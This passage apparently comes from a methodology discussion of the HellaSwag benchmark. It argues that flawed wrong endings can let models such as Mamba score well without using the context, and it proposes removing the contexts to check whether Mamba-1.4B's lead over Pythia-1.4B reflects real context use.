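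Flawed wrong endings are a more serious problem for a claim about design. A model can reject a garbled ending from a few neighbouring words, without using the context. A component that helps with neighbouring words, such as the short convolution in Mamba-2, might therefore raise a HellaSwag score without making the model any better at working out what happens next. The lead would appear again on new questions with the same kind of flaws, but it would be weak evidence of better common sense.

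Mamba-1.4B leads Pythia-1.4B by 7.0 points on HellaSwag, and researchers can easily check where that lead comes from by running both models with the contexts removed. If most of the lead remained, it would come mainly from recognising well-formed endings. If it disappeared, Mamba would be making better use of the context, which is closer to what the test is supposed to measure.
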